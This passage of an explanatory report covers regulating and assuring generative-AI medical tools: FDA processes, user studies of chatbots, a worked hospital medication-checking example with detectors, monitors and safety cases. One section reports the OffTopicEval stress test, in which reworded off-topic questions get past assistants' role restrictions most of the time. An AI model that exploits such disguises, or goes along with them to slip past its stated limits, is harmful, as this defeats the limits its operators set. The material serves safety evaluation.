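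The company first put hundreds of questions to the system several times each to check that its answers were consistent. It then compared the system with board-certified specialists and finally tested it with clinicians from different backgrounds. These tests used about 900 questions in total and produced a "safety index" of 0.26. Hardian Health interprets this as a very low risk of harm but does not define the index, so readers can't convert it into a failure rate. Even if none of 900 independent questions had produced a harmful answer, the zero-failure bound on the rate of harmful answers would still be about one in 300.

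Other announcements are less informative. In September 2026, *Qure.ai's Clinical Decision Support System Aira Among World's First* announced class IIb certification for software that gives health workers recommendations based on national guidelines. It lists ten pilot sites but gives no accuracy results, and it does not state that the software uses a language model. Tandem's account of its own certification does not confirm that its software uses one either. Two American tools that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, received breakthrough designations in 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this designation supports development and review but does not permit a company to market the device.

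### What a manufacturer may change

A supplier may replace a general model several times during a device's life. US law lets a manufacturer get the FDA's agreement to some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed tests and limits. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, according to *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, and only 12 of the records mentioned such a plan.

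UpDoc's plan covers changes to default settings, new insulin products, additional dosing features, the user interface and new ways of entering data. Every change must keep the dose calculation deterministic, and the updated software must pass all of its automated tests. Data imported from another source must exactly match manually entered values. None of the categories explicitly includes replacing a language model. The company must assess whether any change outside the plan requires a new application.

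The plan counts support for Spanish or Mandarin in patient instructions and on screen as an interface improvement, which is reasonable for translated menus. But if patients also began to talk to the app in Mandarin, there would be a distribution shift in the conversational part's inputs, and tests of the dose calculation would not show whether the app still recorded their readings correctly.

The FDA's broader guidance is unfinished. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025, recommends what manufacturers of AI devices should include in their applications to the agency, on topics such as risk assessment, data management and a description of the model. In July 2026 the FDA's website still labelled it a draft, "not for implementation".

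### When patients ask the questions

Patients can fail to reach the right answer even when the model they are using is able to produce it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised study later published in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms. The 1,298 participants, members of the public in the UK, had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some got help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

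When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with about 47% for the control group. On their own, the models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

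In the transcripts, participants often left out important details because they had to decide for themselves what the model needed to know. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, but many participants did not use the suggestion. The models had usually suggested wrong conditions as well, and participants had no good way to choose between them. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

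Some of the failures came from the models themselves. They were much worse at choosing a course of action than at naming conditions, even when given the full scenario, and small differences in wording could change their advice. Other failures arose in the exchange between model and user. For example, an interface that asked about the onset and severity of a headache might have obtained details the user had left out.

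Bean's team also found that two cheaper tests, medical exam questions and conversations with patients simulated by another language model, did not predict how people would perform. This weakness is different from the contamination and prompt effects that inflate benchmark scores. Even an accurate exam score can be a poor guide to how a model will perform in a conversation where nobody presents the problem as an exam question.

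The participants were acting out written descriptions, so they may have been less careful than people who were actually ill. They might also have found it harder to answer follow-up questions about symptoms they did not have. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. The study is good evidence that a model's score on its own can't replace a test with users, but weaker evidence of how large the gap between the two results is today.

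### When clinicians get a second opinion

A later and much larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), found a benefit from AI Consult, a tool based on an OpenAI model, at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads the clinician's electronic notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. Independent doctors looked for errors in a sample of visits by clinicians with and without the tool.

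| | Bean and colleagues | Korom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,298 members of the public | Clinicians, over 39,849 visits |
| Cases | Ten written scenarios | Real patients |
| Who supplied the information | The user, in a chat | The clinician's notes on the visit |
| What the user did with the output | Relied on it to reach a decision | Checked a decision already made |
| Main result | No better than the control group | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors |

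The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. But Korom's study avoided two of the problems in Bean's, because trained staff recorded the relevant facts and could recognise a poor suggestion. Korom and colleagues also report that the benefit depended on fitting the tool into clinicians' routines and encouraging them to use it. The result therefore applies to the model as it was deployed, and a hospital that installed the same model without that work might not see the same benefit.

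The percentages are relative reductions in errors that reviewers found, and the study did not show that patients recovered better. OpenAI took part in the research. Even with these limits, the study is better evidence for this use than an exam score because it measured decisions about real patients. It does not support giving the same model directly to patients, who would have to supply the notes and judge the advice themselves.

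### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA has been asking outside experts how to evaluate such products. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee first met in November 2024, and Medtech Insight's *Generative AI Devices The Focus Of First FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee* reports that members discussed testing before approval, the balance of benefit and risk, and monitoring afterwards. The second meeting, in November 2025, considered generative devices for mental health. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines these as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. A person in distress could have much the same conversation with a broadly available tool, but the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on such tools.

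ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that committee members emphasised how easily AI output can influence users, how hard it is to monitor users for suicidal thoughts, and the possible effects of long-term use. A benchmark of psychiatric knowledge would not test for any of these concerns.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates risk by how much the device does by itself, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by how badly a wrong output could harm someone. The FDA accepts that nobody can test every input a device might receive. It suggests a process modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge, safety behaviour,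 communication and ability to generalise. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in clinical or realistic conditions, with methods ranging from past patient records to a randomised trial.

Like approval of a general model, a medical licence covers patients whom no examiner foresaw. But examiners can assume a lot about a human candidate, for instance that someone who can diagnose a brain haemorrhage from a written case will also ask a patient when the headache began. Bean's results suggest that this assumption is unsafe for a language model. They also suggest that testing on past records isn't enough for a device meant for patients, because the records don't show what a patient would leave out of a conversation. Such a device needs a test in which people like its intended users ask the questions.

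The FDA has not adopted any of this. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments.

The FDA is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. That approach would suit a tool like AI Consult, where a clinician sees the patient and keeps a record. It is riskier for an app that advises people at home. If the app wrongly tells someone to rest in a dark room, its records may show only that the conversation ended.

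## How are unforeseen cases handled in service, and how is the safety case made?

If regulators accept more uncertainty before approval, safety depends more on how the system handles unfamiliar cases in service. Engineers usually put several safeguards around a model, so that a mistake can hurt someone only if it gets past all of them. As with several versions of the same program, multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is valid only if their failures are independent. An unforeseen case may defeat several safeguards for the same reason, so the calculation can make the combination look safer than it is.

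Suppose a hospital uses an instruction-tuned model to read the medication orders that doctors type as free text. The hospital handles 100,000 orders a month, of which 500 contain a dangerous dose. The model flags orders it classes as dangerous for a pharmacist to review, and a separate program, the monitor, checks the rest. The model misses 1% of dangerous orders, and the monitor misses 5% of those. Out of 10,000 dangerous orders, the model therefore misses 100, and the monitor misses 5 of those.

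The hospital then starts prescribing a class of drugs that patients inject once a week. The tool was not tested on any drugs of this kind. A doctor who means to prescribe 5 mg a week types "5 mg daily".

### Stating where the tool may operate

The hospital begins by defining an operational design domain. This might be typed orders in English for adult inpatients, limited to drugs on the hospital's approved list.

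The idea comes from automated driving. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends it to general models. Khlaaf argues that such a model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risks without a stated domain, and she calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She points out that aviation authorities likewise approve a particular design under specific airworthiness requirements, rather than assessing a generic vehicle for every purpose.

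Under Khlaaf's taxonomy, assessors consider the application, the people involved, the routes data takes into and out of the system, protected characteristics and the organisation's assets. She includes protected characteristics because AI's harms often fall on particular groups. In a dosing tool, some of these characteristics, such as age and pregnancy, also affect which dose is safe.

The hospital's wording has a gap because the weekly injections enter the domain automatically when the pharmacy adds them to the approved list, even though nobody has tested the tool on them. If the domain had named the tested drugs instead, orders for these injections would have been outside it.

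A written domain must also be enforced, and the simplest way is to describe it in the model's prompt. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on 20 open models in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants with narrow roles, listing what each could and could not discuss. They then asked questions within those roles and 3,351 exam questions outside them. They also had another language model rewrite the exam questions to look like requests the assistant should answer, without changing what they asked. The table gives the English-language results for four of the models, in per cent.

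| Model | Answered questions within its role | Refused plainly off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |

On average, Qwen-3, Llama-3.3 and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model failed to refuse 12% of the plainly off-topic questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (The paper's text gives the second failure rate as 70.72%, but its results show that this is the drop in the refusal rate from plain to disguised questions.) Mistral was much better at refusing disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Prompts that referred the model back to its stated policy helped considerably, and newer models may do better without them.

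An order for a weekly injection is probably harder to detect than any of these questions, because it is a genuine medication order. A conventional program could look up the drug in a list of tested drugs, but this works less well if the doctor types an abbreviation or "restart her usual jab" instead of a standard name.

### Recognising an unfamiliar order

The hospital can also compare each new order with past ones. A common method represents an order as a vector h, a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activity, and calculates its distance from typical orders:

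s = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average vector of past orders and Σ describes how they vary. If s exceeds a threshold, the order goes to a pharmacist. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a related method. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activity into recurring features, to describe how that activity develops from layer to layer. It then scores how far a new request departs from the usual pattern.

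That method learns only from permitted requests, which is convenient because nobody has a collection of unforeseen orders. But it means the hospital can control only the detector's false alarm rate. If 5% of past orders exceed the threshold, about 5% of similar new orders will cause false alarms, but the calculation doesn't limit how many unfamiliar orders will score below the threshold and go undetected.

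Detection is especially difficult in text because an order can have a new meaning and contain only familiar words, whereas snow changes almost every part of a photograph of a road. "5 mg daily" is probably among the most common phrases in the hospital's records, and the detector has no past orders from which to learn that patients should not take this drug daily. It could easily score a misspelt order for a common painkiller as more unusual.

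In a plot of such vectors by Lei and colleagues, the disguised questions lie closer on average to the permitted ones than the original questions do. Plots like this are only a rough guide to distance, but the shift is consistent with the models' high failure rate on disguised questions.

### The model and its monitor

An order that passes these checks reaches the model. The model's 1% miss rate is invented, but similar error rates are realistic in related work. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* reports that dispensing errors, such as supplying the wrong drug or strength, can exceed 1%, and that recent systems for recognising pills in images are more than 98% accurate. An unsafe order that the model misses is hard to notice because it looks the same as a safe one to everyone who handles it afterwards.

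The runtime monitor is meant to catch those misses. *Watchdogs and Oracles* describes three layers of monitoring: searching the model's output for forbidden patterns, enforcing field-specific safety rules, and predicting violations before they happen. It presents these as a direction for research and reports no miss rates, so a hospital would have to measure its own. In the example, the monitor enforces a safety rule by extracting the drug and dose from the order, calculating the daily total and comparing it with a maximum in a table.

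The chance that a dangerous order gets past both components is

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the model missed)

which is 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000. The second factor can differ greatly from the monitor's overall miss rate. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of all dangerous orders, which is 500 in 10,000. If its failures are unrelated to the model's, about 5 of the model's 100 misses will be among those 500. But all 100 could be among them, and the monitor would then add no protection.

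For the weekly injections, the model and the monitor both wrongly accept 5 mg as a daily dose. The model does so because most past orders were for daily doses. The monitor does so because someone entered the weekly maximum of 5 mg in its table as the daily maximum. It still catches an order for 50 mg, but not one for 5 mg every day.

If the monitor catches only half of the model's misses on these drugs, 50 in 10,000 dangerous orders get past both components, ten times as many as before. This is the result even if the model still misses only 1% of dangerous orders on the new drugs. If it missed 10%, 500 in 10,000 would get past both.

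The hospital's overall statistics may barely change. If the new drugs account for 2% of dangerous orders, the miss rate across all drugs rises only from 5 to 5.9 in 10,000.

Testing the combination also takes more data than testing either component, because only the orders that the model misses can be used to estimate the second factor. A test with 10,000 dangerous orders produces about 100 such misses. If the monitor also misses 5 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on such orders runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%.

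### Falling back to something simple

When a check fails, the system needs a safe alternative. Control engineers have a standard design for this called the simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine and a much simpler one takes over if a monitor detects danger. Engineers verify the simple controller and the switch by conventional methods, so the safety argument doesn't rely on the complex controller.

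The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. If R is the set of states from which it can keep the machine safe, the rule is:

use the complex controller only if every state it could reach before the next check is in R

For a car whose simple controller only brakes, R contains the combinations of speed and distance at which it can still stop in time.

The hospital's equivalent is to hold an order until a pharmacist has checked it. This is simple but not always safe, because a late antibiotic can harm a patient. The hospital needs a time limit and a separate rule for urgent orders. It also needs enough pharmacists to check the held orders, since about 27,000 a month would go to them if the tool declined legitimate orders as often as Mistral declined legitimate questions in Lei's test.

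Simplex gives a weaker guarantee for text than for a car. A car's sensors can measure its speed and distance, so engineers can calculate whether it is still in R. A monitor for text has to interpret what an order means to determine whether it is dangerous, so the switch may depend on the same kind of reading that the model got wrong.

### The pharmacist's review

A human reviewer can recognise problems that no engineer anticipated, but the tool affects how carefully the reviewer looks. Suppose the model catches 495 of the 500 dangerous orders each month and also flags 5% of the safe ones, or 4,975 orders. Only about 9% of its alerts are correct, so a pharmacist who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row could well dismiss a real one that follows.

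People can also trust a tool too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

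Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Twelve of the 40 later suggestions were wrong, so these figures don't transfer directly to a tool that is rarely wrong. Rarer errors might make people even less likely to check.

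Warnings can reduce the problem. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light is itself a runtime monitor. All three models could be wrong about a new drug, and a green light might then make a doctor less careful.

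In the medication example, the most dangerous orders reach the pharmacist without any alert. Suppose a pharmacist would catch 80% of them without the tool, but only 50% when the tool shows nothing wrong. Of the 50 in 10,000 that get past the model and the monitor, 25 would then reach patients instead of 10.

### Silent running and staged release

A hospital can look for such problems before the tool influences treatment. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model on new cases in its intended setting without affecting patient care. The hospital would run the tool on every order for several months, hide its output from staff and later compare it with the pharmacists' decisions.

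Part of the NHS tried a chest X-ray tool this way. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the tool's output during the trial. The team used the results to choose settings and prepare a safety case under DCB0160, an NHS standard for managing clinical risk when organisations deploy health IT.

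Silent running exposes the tool to the hospital's real mix of orders, including kinds that no tester thought of. But it reveals only errors that someone can recognise. If both the tool and the pharmacists missed a dangerous order, the records will show it as safe. Staff also never see the output, so a silent trial can't measure how much they would rely on it.

A six-month trial is also short compared with the time between rare failures. The hospital would see about 3,000 dangerous orders in that time and could expect one or two to get past both the model and the monitor. If doctors ordered no weekly injections during the trial, it would provide no evidence about how the system handles them.

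After a silent trial, the hospital can release the tool in stages. It could start with the tool on one ward, with pharmacists still checking every order, and expand its use only if results stay within limits the hospital set beforehand. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* also calls for stress tests with unusual inputs, such as X-rays distorted by metal implants, before a tool moves beyond silent evaluation. Tests of the medication tool could include drugs with unusual dosing schedules.

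Hospitals have little agreed guidance on any of this. A review led by Adelaide University researchers found huge variation in how organisations run silent trials and which measures they use (*Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Adelaide University, 2026).

### Incidents and updates

The hospital may first learn about the problem with weekly injections from an incident report. To find the cause, investigators need the text of the order, the versions of the model, prompt and monitor, the output of each component, and the pharmacist's response. They can then search past orders for other cases with the same cause. Near misses are just as informative, because an unflagged overdose that a pharmacist happens to notice reveals the same fault as one that harms a patient.

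It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how clinical AI fares after deployment, found many papers that call for reporting structures, feedback channels and rules for withdrawing a model, but limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

After an update, the hospital has to test the whole system again, even if the new model is better. Suppose the supplier releases a version that misses 0.5% of dangerous orders instead of 1%. The old model's misses included many simple overdoses, which the monitor caught. The new model catches those, and most of its remaining misses involve unusual schedules. If the monitor misses half of them, then

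0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or 25 in 10,000, which is five times the old rate. A test of the model alone would have shown an improvement.

The same applies to changes in the prompt, the monitor's table or the list of drugs. The hospital can rerun its saved orders, as the refinery can with its marked logs. It can also add orders based on incidents, and run the new version silently alongside the old one before switching.

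### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case brings this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. They emphasise that engineers should start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they decommission the system.

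A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the model misses 1% of dangerous orders". Evidence is a record such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, such as why last year's orders are a fair sample of next month's. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for advanced AI for leaving out the argument and attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

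*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is simply safe from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. An instruction-tuned model normally needs a constrained claim.

A good safety case also records defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be wrong. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) describes eliminative argumentation, in which engineers build confidence in a claim by listing its defeaters and dealing with each one.

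AMLAS, a method from the University of York, shows how to build such a case for a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements it must meet.
2. Translate those requirements into measurable ones for the model.
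3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the trained model.
6. Integrate it into the full system and test it there.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. The top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and reports that the process generates 34 pieces of evidence.

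AMLAS focuses on supervised learning completed before the system enters service. The hospital, like a car maker that buys a general model, would need the supplier's evidence for stages 3 and 4. Without it, most of the safety argument has to rest on tests of the finished model.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, also centres on a safety case. It lists topics that the case must address and requires independent assessment, but sets no accuracy threshold. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to show whether a claim still holds. The hospital could have counted orders for drugs absent from its tests. The count would have risen above zero with the first order for a weekly injection, before anyone was hurt.

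### The medication tool's safety case

Suppose the hospital can tolerate 10 unflagged orders in every 10,000 dangerous ones. Its top claim is:

At most 10 in 10,000 dangerous orders get past both the model and the monitor, provided they are typed English orders for approved drugs for adult inpatients.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Orders outside the stated domain go to a pharmacist | Results on orders for children, unlisted drugs and other languages | An abbreviation may conceal an unlisted drug |
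| The model misses about 1% of dangerous orders | It missed 300 of 30,000 in a test | The test orders may be easier than real ones |
| The monitor misses about 5% of the model's misses, for every drug on the approved list | It missed 15 of those 300 | The two may make the same mistakes on some drugs |
| Pharmacists check held orders in time | Response times from the first ward | Nights and weekends may be slower |
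| Engineers repeat the tests before changing the model, prompt or monitor | Change records and test reports | The supplier may change the model without notice |

The argument is that a dangerous order within the domain goes unflagged only if both components miss it. In the test, both missed it 15 times in 30,000, or 5 in 10,000. The hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 7.7 in 10,000, which is within its limit.

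The claim that the monitor misses 5% of the dangerous orders that the model fails to flag covers every drug on the approved list. It stops being true when the weekly injections are introduced, because the monitor misses half of such orders for the new drugs. For these drugs, 50 in 10,000 dangerous orders go unflagged, which is five times the hospital's limit. The table's results are still accurate for the drugs in the test.

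The hospital had recorded the right doubt but closed it on too little evidence. Its engineers compared the monitor's results across drug classes and found none with unusually many misses, but the comparison could not include a class that was absent from the test. The rule about changes didn't help either, because it did not cover the approved list.

The failure also weakens the safety case for the model. AMLAS lets engineers set a less demanding requirement for a machine-learning component when conventional components provide redundancy. The hospital accepted a 1% miss rate because it expected the monitor to catch most of the misses. For the weekly injections, the model could miss at most 0.2% of dangerous orders without exceeding the limit.

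The quickest repair is to replace "drugs on the approved list" with a list of the drugs in the test. Pharmacists would check all orders for weekly injections themselves until engineers had corrected the monitor's table and tested the system on those drugs. In the meantime, the top claim would be true again but would cover fewer orders.

### Can a safety case justify a decision already taken?

People usually write a safety case because they want to put a system into service, so they may select evidence that supports a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that become bureaucratic exercises in confirmation. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. A public review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had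 assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Feakins and colleagues see a similar risk in current proposals for advanced AI, which mostly justify deployment after developers have finished the model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a safety case properly involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so it can influence the design.

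Starting the safety case early doesn't remove the incentive to confirm its claims, so the case also needs independent challenge. For the hospital, a team from another organisation could look for reasons why the claims might be false. The team would need access to the raw test results and the authority to delay the release. Someone who asked which drugs were among the model's 300 misses would have discovered that the evidence did not cover the whole approved list.

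Independent reviewers may disagree about which doubts are serious. Rohlinger and colleagues analysed two experts' ratings of 171 doubts that a language model had generated about a car's cruise control and a protection system at the CERN particle accelerator. For the cruise control, the experts gave the same rating to the stated reason for a doubt in 56% of cases, while about 57% would be expected by chance, given how often each expert used each rating. Agreement was better on other parts of the doubts, but never more than moderate.

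This is a reason to have several reviewers record their doubts separately, and to require an answer to each doubt even if only one reviewer raises it. Reviewers can still fail to think of weekly injections. If the top claim covers only drugs the hospital has tested, its truth doesn't depend on whether reviewers think of such cases, but the hospital still has to recognise an untested drug when a doctor orders one.
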